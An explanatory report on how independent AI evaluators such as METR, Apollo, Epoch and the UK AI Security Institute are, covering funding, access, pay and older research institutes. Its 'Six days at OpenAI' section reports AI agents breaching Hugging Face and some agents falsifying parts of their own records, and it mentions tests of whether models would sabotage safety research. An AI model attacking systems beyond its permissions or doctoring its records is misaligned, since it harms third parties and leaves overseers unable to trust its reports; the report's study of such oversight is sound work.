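Companies could redact METR's 2026 risk report but not veto it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. METR also says it tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator choosing between them would most want those comparisons. Apollo starts every new project at its most restrictive level of secrecy, and staff have to justify making it more open.

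Under Apollo's latest agreement with OpenAI, six Apollo staff are working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says they have the right to explain what their findings can and cannot establish. Epoch had much less freedom to do this when it built a mathematics test with OpenAI's money.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of original, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had an answer that a computer could check, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. Epoch did not mention in the announcement that OpenAI was paying for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Epoch revised its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

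In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. A company with that access could train a model on the answers, or learn which kinds of mathematics to train it on.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He accepted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

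Epoch published fuller terms later that month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was still finishing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI, so that it could check the company's scores independently. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power in December and that the problem set had since changed. OpenAI said the released model was not the one it had tested.

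Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems, and the gap between the two scores has several innocent explanations. The harm to contributors is easier to establish, because those who didn't know that OpenAI was the client couldn't refuse to work for it. Readers also treated FrontierMath as an independent test for six weeks, although OpenAI, whose models it measured, had paid for it. A contract clause allowing Epoch to name its funder would have prevented both problems.

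### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the incident and set the dates they could examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. METR's edition of their report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes Greenblatt as contracting with METR, and METR's website lists him among its technical staff. METR and Redwood should therefore not count as two separate checks.

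Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms in unusual detail. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began that evening, planning to work for two days. At first they had some of the agents' messages to each other and about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. They asked for more and received the full set of messages late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were and had had little time with the larger sets.

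OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August. On the second visit, they worked out that their roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI's own check put the share at roughly 30 per cent. By the end of the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent. The extra data changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on that visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

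The outside evaluators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but had no direct access to the company's systems. They couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed to its own researchers too. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack, to analyze it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

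OpenAI also had a large say in the questions the investigation covered. Six of the seven closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier article, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. All seven were about the agents or the test. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May. The period the investigators examined began later, on 26 June.

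OpenAI could remove any private information from the public report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. Its comments also led the investigators to change some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, which they had not seen in advance.

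A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the text and could later cut off access or free tokens. Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew that a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

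The commenter goes too far, because the investigators refused to treat the first batch of data as complete, said so in writing, and got much better data as a result. But OpenAI chose to extend the investigation. A less cooperative company could have stopped after two days, leaving the public with a report based on less than a third of the activity.

### A government evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, so it could lose the goodwill of every frontier lab without closing. It publishes tests of named models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI lab.

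Although publicly funded, the institute has still relied on voluntary agreements with companies to test models before release. Public funding also exposes it to politics. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A cut to the institute's budget could also affect nonprofit evaluators, since METR names it among its supporters and Redwood worked with it on a method for arguing that an AI system is under control.

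The five arrangements have different weaknesses:

| Arrangement | Who chose the questions? | Freedom to publish | Freedom to refuse | Survival without the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 risk report | METR | Everything except companies' private information | High, with no fee at stake | Income safe, access lost |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Mostly METR, within OpenAI's limits | Everything except OpenAI's private information | High, with no fee at stake | Income safe, access lost |
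| Apollo's paid assessments | Apollo, on the company's timetable | Findings appear in the company's document and on Apollo's website | Shown once, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubtful if the company is OpenAI |
| Epoch's FrontierMath | Epoch, on commission | Contract hid the funder at first | Epoch could refuse, but contributors lacked the facts | Likely, given its grants |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, within ministers' priorities | Publishes tests of named models | High | Income safe, early access lost |

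### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In all of these cases, the company decided whether to let the evaluator in. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, wants to change that and has founded a nonprofit, Averi, to promote independent audits. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), he says of the companies, "They kind of write their own rules." Brundage and co-authors from 27 other institutions have proposed eight principles for audits, including independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. One of those institutions, Apollo, would gain business if companies had to commission audits.

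The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can add expertise and independent methods, but recommends them "where appropriate". As long as companies decide what is appropriate, they can skip an assessment when they expect bad results. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, argued that companies that write and grade their own tests can produce biased results.

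Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that frontier labs pay for evaluations through a shared AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members and providing the first money. An evaluator would no longer depend on a fee from the company it had just criticised. But all the contributors would share an interest in mild findings, and the cigarette companies also paid for research through a joint council. The Health Effects Institute's main funders were industry and a regulator. An AI fund would need a similar counterweight, such as a government contribution, and a board that the companies didn't appoint.

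Other proposals address how companies choose their auditors. SB 813, a bill that California legislators considered in 2025, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Approval can keep out incompetent auditors, but companies could still look for the most lenient approved one. The Gujarat experiment avoided this by assigning auditors at random.

The main objection to assigning auditors is that few people are qualified. METR's website names about 25 technical staff. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that how much auditing METR does depends partly on whether it could hire enough people without neglecting its top priority, the science of evaluation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff also contributed to the AEF-1 standard for evaluators and helped AI companies develop their safety policies. A regulator that excluded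 everyone who had advised a company, hoped to work there or tested its models for a fee might have nobody left to assign.

The shortage of qualified auditors is a good reason to start small, perhaps with only the most capable models, but it is a weaker argument against paying for audits from a common fund. Much of an audit doesn't need rare expertise. To check whether OpenAI had given them complete records, the investigators took 100 of the agents' messages at random, searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one, and identified a likely author for 99. Forensic accountants and computer security firms do comparable work and could probably learn to do this. The shortage is also partly a result of the present system, because few people will train for a profession whose clients can cancel at any time. Steady income from a common fund would give people more reason to train.

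Neither a fund nor random assignment would guarantee access. A reader of METR's summary of its risk report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." A law requiring an independent audit before a company could release its most capable models would change this, because the company would need the auditor's report. If the company gave the auditor only three days with a model, the auditor could decline to sign the report, and the company would have to delay the release.

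## Can nonprofits keep their researchers when companies pay far more?

A law requiring audits would help outside evaluators only if they could employ people able to do the audits, and frontier labs want to hire the same people. Safety nonprofits have raised salaries to compete, but the labs offer much of their pay in company shares, and a charity has no shares to give.

### Salaries and shares

METR's *Careers* page lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", health insurance and a retirement match of up to 8 per cent of salary, but no shares. In March 2026 METR advertised a research job in Berkeley with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. A METR listing from about 2023 offered $158,000 to $276,000, so pay has risen by around 60 per cent if the two jobs were similar. They may not have been, since another early listing offered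 research engineers up to $420,000.

Nonprofits have a harder time matching the stock that AI companies offer. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the jobs site Zero G Talent. That average includes executives, so a new researcher might receive much less. A few people receive far more. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recounts that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Some new PhD graduates in AI-related fields could command seven-figure salaries, according to *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025).

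The ban on distributing profits, known as the nondistribution constraint, helps protect a nonprofit's mission, but it also prevents the nonprofit from giving staff a stake that grows in value with the organisation. This makes it harder for nonprofits to compete with companies for researchers.

### What a researcher gives up over four years

Suppose METR and OpenAI each offer a researcher a base salary of $350,000, the middle of METR's 2026 range, and OpenAI adds shares worth its 2025 average.

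| Four-year total | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Shares, at their value when granted | none | $6 million |
| Total | $1.4 million | $7.4 million |

The researcher who chooses METR gives up 81 per cent of what OpenAI would pay. This fraction is e / (s + e), where s is the yearly salary and e is the yearly value of the shares.

The answer depends heavily on the shares. If they lost half their value, the researcher would give up 68 per cent. A junior recruit who got a fifth of the average grant would give up 46 per cent. These figures leave out tax, pay rises, any later rise in the shares' value, and the chance of leaving before the shares vest, or fully belong to the employee.

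### What scientists will pay for freedom

Economists have studied how much pay scientists will give up in return for choosing their own questions and publishing the answers. A simple comparison of employers is misleading, because those that allow publication also tend to attract better scientists, who could earn more anywhere. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got round this by comparing several job offers made to the same person. In simplified form, the method estimates β in

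ln(pay offered) = the scientist's own market value + β × freedom to do and publish science

Stern studied job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral posts and found that employers that let researchers publish offered roughly 20 to 25 per cent less. The discount appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person. In that comparison, the scientist's ability is the same in every offer, so it can't explain why one offer is higher than another.

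Researchers differ widely from the average in how much pay they will give up. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms with different rules on publishing. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, while others seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The more able scientists asked for a larger premium because they cared more about publishing.

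That should encourage nonprofits, since the researchers they most want may also be willing to give up the most pay for freedom. But Sauermann and Roach warn that scientists value publishing for different reasons. Someone who wants to advance science may accept lower pay for a whole career, while someone who wants to build a reputation may accept it for a few years and then expect a higher salary or leave. A safety nonprofit could easily mistake the second kind for the first, because both would write good papers and accept the job.

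Researchers also choose employers that suit their priorities. In *A taste for science* (2010), Roach and Sauermann surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. Those who preferred industry cared less about independence and publishing, and more about salary and resources, than those who preferred academic careers. In ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, Sauermann describes later research which found that high-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20 per cent less than their peers at established firms. The graduates at start-ups valued autonomy and the chance to work on cutting-edge technology.

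Discounts of this size would cover only a small part of the gap in AI. A researcher willing to give up a quarter of their total pay would take a $350,000 nonprofit salary over the same salary plus about $117,000 a year in shares. OpenAI's average grant is nearly 13 times that. None of these studies observed people choosing between offers so far apart, so they can't show how many researchers would still choose the nonprofit. An extra million dollars may matter less to someone who already earns $350,000 than Stern's percentages suggest. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone also has reasons to work on safety that a biologist choosing between drug companies did not have.

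Frontier labs also offer some of the benefits that scientists usually have to accept lower pay to get. Their staff publish, within limits, and work with technology that nobody else has. Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that people inside the labs use models months ahead of the public ones. A nonprofit can promise researchers more freedom to choose their questions, but some of those questions may require a model that only a lab has.

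### Universities lost researchers first

Universities have faced this competition for longer than safety nonprofits. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked scientific papers to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. Over roughly the same period, the annual earnings of the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while those of the top 1 per cent in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

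Researchers who left academia for good wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average after they moved. They also obtained far more patents, and their earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to those of academics who changed jobs within academia. Some may have been losing interest in publishing before they left, so the new employer may not have caused the whole drop. The earnings data end in 2021, before the recent surge in pay. Most of the growth in departures came from moves to firms at least 20 years old with 1,000 or more employees, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

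Researchers have left for companies to get more computing power as well as more pay. In 2021 industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities, a rough sign of the gap in computing power. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on researchers leaving universities, describes how Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind to get the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable AI models at over 90 per cent.

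Not all new graduates have gone where the pay is highest. The share of AI PhDs going into industry rose from 40.9 per cent in 2011 to 70.7 per cent in 2022, according to index figures cited by 爱范儿. But the trend has since reversed, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates took jobs in academia. Companies may be competing hardest for people who already have a research record, which would make it easier for a nonprofit to recruit beginners than to keep them.

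Established professors are still leaving for AI companies. A rough count by The Atlantic, relayed by 爱范儿, found more than 80 current or former professors at four of them. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. The losses extend beyond computer science. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider that she worries about losing faculty, and two of her professors are away this year, according to *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026).

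### When senior people leave

The best evidence on what an institution loses comes from Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They counted 211 AI professors who fully or partially left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups. They then looked at whether students from the affected universities founded AI companies.

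Gofman and Jin found that when their measure of departures by tenured professors rose by one standard deviation four to six years before students graduated, nearly 5 per cent fewer of those students became AI founders. Those who did raised about 20 per cent less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million from the average. Departures one to three years before graduation and departures by untenured staff had no significant effect. They argue that the timing matters because students who arrived after a senior professor had left never learned what that professor knew, while students already enrolled had learned some of it.

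Universities that lost professors still attracted as many PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships, so weaker recruits were unlikely to be the cause. Start-ups in other areas of information technology showed no similar effect, so a general problem at those universities is also less likely.

The study measures companies founded, which is very different from independent research on AI risks, but the delay is still a useful warning. A safety nonprofit that lost its most experienced evaluators might keep publishing good reports for a while by relying on the methods they had designed and the colleagues they had trained. The damage would appear later, when the nonprofit had to judge a new kind of model or resist a company's redactions and had no one left with experience of doing so.

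There is no comparable study of safety nonprofits. METR's salary offers show that it has to compete for researchers, but not how many it has lost or whether they left for money.

### Critics who may need a job

Company pay can affect research even when the researcher doesn't leave for a company job. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who previously worked at MIT, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic, and that just knowing companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend. In May 2026, Casper said publicly that he would never work for a large technology company. He said a friend on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. If so, ties to a company can help a researcher's career even outside that company.

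Casper's account is an anecdote about other people's thoughts. No one has shown that an AI safety researcher softened a finding to get a job. Better evidence comes from fields where officials make many similar decisions that economists can compare. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, so it didn't require a job offer.

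Hoping for a job in industry can also make people stricter. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Overall, the results were consistent with the idea that lawyers bound for private firms pursued cases more aggressively to show their skill, although in some groups they seemed to go easier. An AI evaluator might likewise impress a lab by finding a flaw that its own staff had missed. That incentive probably works well for finding technical flaws, but it would give evaluators much less reason to argue that the lab shouldn't have built the model at all.

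Once people join a company, the pressure on what they publish is more direct. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and employees of AI companies, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. Carson did not name the companies, so readers can't check his claim or learn why the companies blocked the papers.

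People who move from an AI company to a nonprofit may still own shares in the company, which can create another conflict of interest. People debated how such shares affect loyalty in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit while a share sale was pending. A nonprofit that asks its researchers only about job applications would not find out about their shares.

### People who have all worked together

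The careers of prominent people in AI safety suggest how the professional norms that DiMaggio and Powell described could spread:

- Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute before leading Resolution, the research organisation that Coefficient funds.
- Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and was later a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.
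- Ajeya Cotra worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, before joining METR.
- Holden Karnofsky went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

These careers show that a small group of people has moved between funders, evaluators, government and labs. Its members have disagreed publicly about how dangerous AI is and what companies should do. But they may share a sense of which questions are serious, and that is harder to notice from inside the group.

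Research on AI papers gives some indirect evidence that working for a company changes what researchers produce. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that company researchers tended to specialise in methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and paid less attention to ethics and to applications such as health. Akcigit and colleagues cite work showing that scholars who move to industry produce less novel research. Neither finding separates the employer's effect from the choices of people who already wanted that kind of work, and neither covers researchers who spend three years at a company and then return to a nonprofit.

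A simple test would be to compare the projects that former lab employees and other staff at the same nonprofit propose, before managers choose among them. If both groups proposed similar work, their shared outlook would either have come from outside the labs or have already spread through the organisation.

### The case for letting people go

Many people in AI safety would regard some of these departures as successes. Frontier labs train the models, so a researcher who understands how models deceive people may prevent more harm by designing a lab's safeguards than by describing the problem from outside. Tsimerman's arrival strengthens OpenAI's safety staff, even if the University of Toronto is weaker while he is on leave.

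Researchers who can change employers also have some power over the companies. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 to do much the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a company's commitment to safety was becoming a factor in the competition for talent. A lab that neglects safety may lose people it needs. Researchers have this power only while another lab has a better reputation for safety and wants to hire them.

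Outsiders benefit when researchers leave companies. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that data on how people use ChatGPT can't show whether a company is about to replace a worker. Mishkin had worked with the data, while an outsider could only have guessed this. An evaluator that employs former lab staff can also learn from them which records exist and which answers should raise suspicion.

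Knowledge probably moves into companies more easily than it comes out, judging by the 65 per cent drop in papers. The benefit of someone joining a company also depends on whom it would otherwise have hired. If it could have found someone nearly as good, the move makes little difference there, but a nonprofit with 25 technical staff loses 4 per cent of them and perhaps its only expert on a subject. The argument for moving is therefore stronger for someone with a rare skill that the company lacks and will use, and weaker for an evaluator whose main value comes from working outside the company.

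### Ways to keep people

Higher pay is the most obvious remedy, and donors could now afford it. Giving each of METR's roughly 25 technical staff an extra $1.5 million a year, to match OpenAI's average stock compensation, would cost $37.5 million a year. American charities also owe a 21 per cent federal tax on pay above $1 million, which would add about $4.5 million if base salaries were $350,000. The total, about $42 million a year, is more than the roughly $35 million a year that Coefficient's staff recommended for Redwood. METR would then need a very large donor to keep its researchers, which would replace some of its exposure to the labs with exposure to that donor.

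A nonprofit probably doesn't need to match company salaries, since some researchers will accept less. It could pay enough for staff to afford a house and children near San Francisco, and rely on freedom and the mission to make up the difference. Very high pay might also attract the wrong people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese report on competition for AI talent. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (2026), Sanders and Schneier argue that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven structures instead of offering enormous pay to attract stars. Such structures would also make a nonprofit less vulnerable to losing any one person.

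Secondments let people work in a lab for a fixed time and then return with what they have learned. Universities already do something similar, since many of the professors at AI companies are officially on leave. But 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which relays a report by The Information, says that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. Gonzalez says it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to students with little equipment. According to 爱范儿's account of the study of 42,000 researchers, about 70 per cent of the academics who moved to companies were still in industry five years later. A secondment is more likely to end as planned if it is short, the nonprofit keeps paying the salary, and the researcher has a project waiting at home. Apollo's four-month placement at OpenAI meets the first of these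 conditions.

Fellowships such as MATS pair beginners with experienced safety researchers for a few months, so a nonprofit can see their work before hiring them. Nonprofits can replace junior staff fairly quickly this way, but Gofman and Jin's results suggest that losing senior people does the lasting damage, and fellows need those people as teachers. Anthropic also runs a fellowship, which adds to the supply of safety researchers and introduces many of them to the field through a frontier lab.

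Conflict rules can limit the harm from job offers without stopping people from leaving. METR and several other nonprofits are in California, where the law voids nearly all contracts that bar someone from taking a job after leaving an employer. An evaluator there generally can't bar staff from joining a lab for a year after they leave. But it can require them to report job talks with a company and take them off work about that company as soon as the talks begin. The rule would depend on staff reporting honestly, and it wouldn't cover a researcher who is only hoping for an offer.

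## Which research institutes have stayed independent for decades, and how?

Most AI safety nonprofits are young, and few have faced the loss of a founder, a long quarrel with a funder or a stock market crash. Some older research institutes have survived all three. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton pay for their work mainly with returns from their endowments, which are pools of invested capital. Germany's Max Planck Society is funded by taxes, RAND mostly by government contracts, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle largely by one donor's fortune.

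| Institute | Who controls the board | Who chooses the questions | How long money is promised | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI | Trustees elect their successors | Each investigator | Seven years, renewable | Each investigator |
| Institute for Advanced Study | Trustees elect their successors | Each professor | Until retirement, for professors | Each professor |
| Max Planck Society | Members elect a senate, which elects the president | Each institute's directors | Until retirement, for directors | Its scientists |
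| RAND | Trustees elect their successors | RAND and its clients together | Up to five years for its main contracts, renewable | RAND, except for secret work |
| Ai2 | Three of seven directors in 2024 had ties to the donor's family or companies | Ai2, within what its funders will support | One year at a time until 2026, now by proposal | Ai2, which also releases its data and code |

### Living off an endowment

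Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld sold their department store to Macy's in 1929 and gave $5 million the next year to start the Institute for Advanced Study. Its professors have no courses to teach and don't need grants to keep their jobs.

The institute's hardest test came in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of the institute's director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was also a trustee of the institute and wanted Oppenheimer gone. The professors publicly backed Oppenheimer, and the trustees re-elected him that October. The government didn't pay the professors' salaries, so it had little to threaten them with. But Oppenheimer's fame may have protected him as much as the endowment did.

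An institute free from outside control can still be divided over who makes its decisions. In 1973 the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, Carl Kaysen, and its trustees offered a professorship to the sociologist Robert Bellah after most of the faculty had voted against it. The dispute reached the newspapers, and Bellah never took up the post.

An endowment also protects cheap research better than expensive research. When the mathematician John von Neumann built one of the first modern computers at the institute, much of the money came from the Army, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. A safety nonprofit that needs a lot of computing power is closer to his position than to that of a professor whose research needs little equipment.

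HHMI is far richer, with more than $20 billion, but it was not independent for its first three decades. Howard Hughes set it up in 1953, gave it his aircraft company and made himself the only trustee. It spent little on science compared with the value of the company. Hughes died in 1976 without a valid will, and HHMI became independent only when a Delaware court appointed a new board in 1984. The board sold the company the following year for about $5 billion.

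Even that much money may not remove political pressure. In February 2025, weeks after President Trump issued orders against diversity programmes, HHMI abruptly ended a $60 million scheme to make university science teaching more inclusive. It didn't publicly attribute the decision to the orders, and the trustees may have had other reasons. But HHMI had a good deal to lose, because it depends on a favourable tax status and its investigators work at universities that rely on federal grants.

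### The Howard Hughes comparison

HHMI pays scientists to follow their own ideas for years, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, mostly pays for planned projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) used this difference to study how long, flexible funding affects research.

At the time of the study, HHMI appointed most investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. Investigators could drop a failing project without asking permission. If HHMI did not renew them, it funded them for two more years so that they could find other money without closing their laboratories. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and tied the scientist to experiments set out in advance.

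Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended mainly on NIH grants. HHMI picks people who are already doing unusually well, so a plain comparison would give it credit for talent it had only spotted. The economists therefore estimated each scientist's chance of appointment, p, from facts such as career age, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers. They then compared how the output of the two groups changed. In simplified form:

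effect = average change for HHMI investigators − weighted average change for prizewinners, where each prizewinner's weight is p / (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 50 per cent chance of appointment has a weight of 1, while one with a 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.11. The comparison therefore gives the most weight to prizewinners whom HHMI could easily have chosen. Comparing changes also removes any fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong taste for risk. The economists dropped scientists who had no close match in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners.

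They estimated that appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent. The increase was 55 per cent for papers among the most cited 5 per cent in their year, and 97 per cent for those among the most cited 1 per cent. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Their papers changed subject more than the prizewinners' did and had newer keywords. One would expect more failures and more new subjects if the funding led people to take risks, and they are harder to explain if HHMI had simply picked future stars.

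The two groups' output was nearly the same for about three years after appointment, and a gap opened only after four or five. A funder that judged these scientists at the end of a three-year grant would therefore have seen no benefit. HHMI allowed for this in its reviews. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements had a clear effect only on the second decision.

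These results don't show that a longer term would have the same effect by itself. HHMI investigators also got detailed advice from leading scientists, more prestige and bigger budgets. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH grantees. The selection panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Nintil, a blog about science policy, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that HHMI's approach would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how far the programme could grow, or at what cost.

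*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) gives one reason why few funders are so patient. Funders can't easily see how hard a scientist worked or how risky a project was, so when a project fails, they can't easily tell whether the scientist was bold or lazy. Rewarding results gives scientists a reason to work hard, but it also pushes them towards safe projects. HHMI can rely less on rewarding results because it chooses people with long records of hard work, and a new safety nonprofit doesn't have such a record.

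The study measured citations and research topics, and none of the scientists in it were under pressure from a company. It is relevant to independence mainly because scientists who were free to change their questions did so. Researchers at a safety nonprofit with one-year grants might have the same formal freedom but be afraid to use it, since they could lose the next grant if a project failed.

### Public money under scientific self-government

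The Max Planck Society grew out of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which opened in 1911 and got most of its early money from bankers and industrialists. Hyperinflation had destroyed most of the older society's capital by the end of 1923, and it turned to the state for support.

The harm from that dependence became clear in 1933, when the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants. The society applied the order to institutes that got more than half their money from the state, so some scientists at privately funded institutes could therefore stay for a time. Lise Meitner, who later helped explain nuclear fission, kept her post until 1938. She worked at a chemistry institute that industry largely paid for, and she was also an Austrian citizen.

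After the war the Max Planck Society took over many of the old institutes. It is a private association, but the federal government and the German states pay for most of its work in equal shares. They have agreed to raise its core budget by 3 per cent a year until 2030. Scientists decide how to spend the money. The society appoints outstanding researchers as directors and lets them choose their subjects and staff, an approach it calls the Harnack principle after the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's first president. Panels of outside scientists review each institute every few years. The German constitution protects freedom of research, so a minister who tried to dictate a study would face legal trouble as well as opposition from scientists.

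Self-government gives most of this freedom to roughly 300 directors. A junior researcher depends on a director for a contract, a project and a reference, and may have less choice of subject than a peer at a university. And if all the directors in a field wrongly think a question is foolish, no institute is likely to study it.

In February 2024 the Max Planck Society ended its contract with the anthropologist Ghassan Hage after a newspaper accused him of antisemitism over social media posts about Israel. Hage rejected the accusation and defended his posts as political criticism. The society said the posts were incompatible with its values, and a labour court dismissed his lawsuit that December. There is no public evidence that a minister asked for his removal, but the dispute suggests that scientific self-government protects scientists' choice of research questions better than their public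 statements on subjects funders care about deeply.

### One large client

RAND began in 1945 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company to advise the Army Air Forces on future weapons. Rival manufacturers suspected that Douglas would get inside information. Douglas worried that the military would turn down its aircraft to avoid looking biased. In 1948 RAND became a separate nonprofit, and the Ford Foundation lent it $100,000 without interest and guaranteed a $300,000 bank loan.

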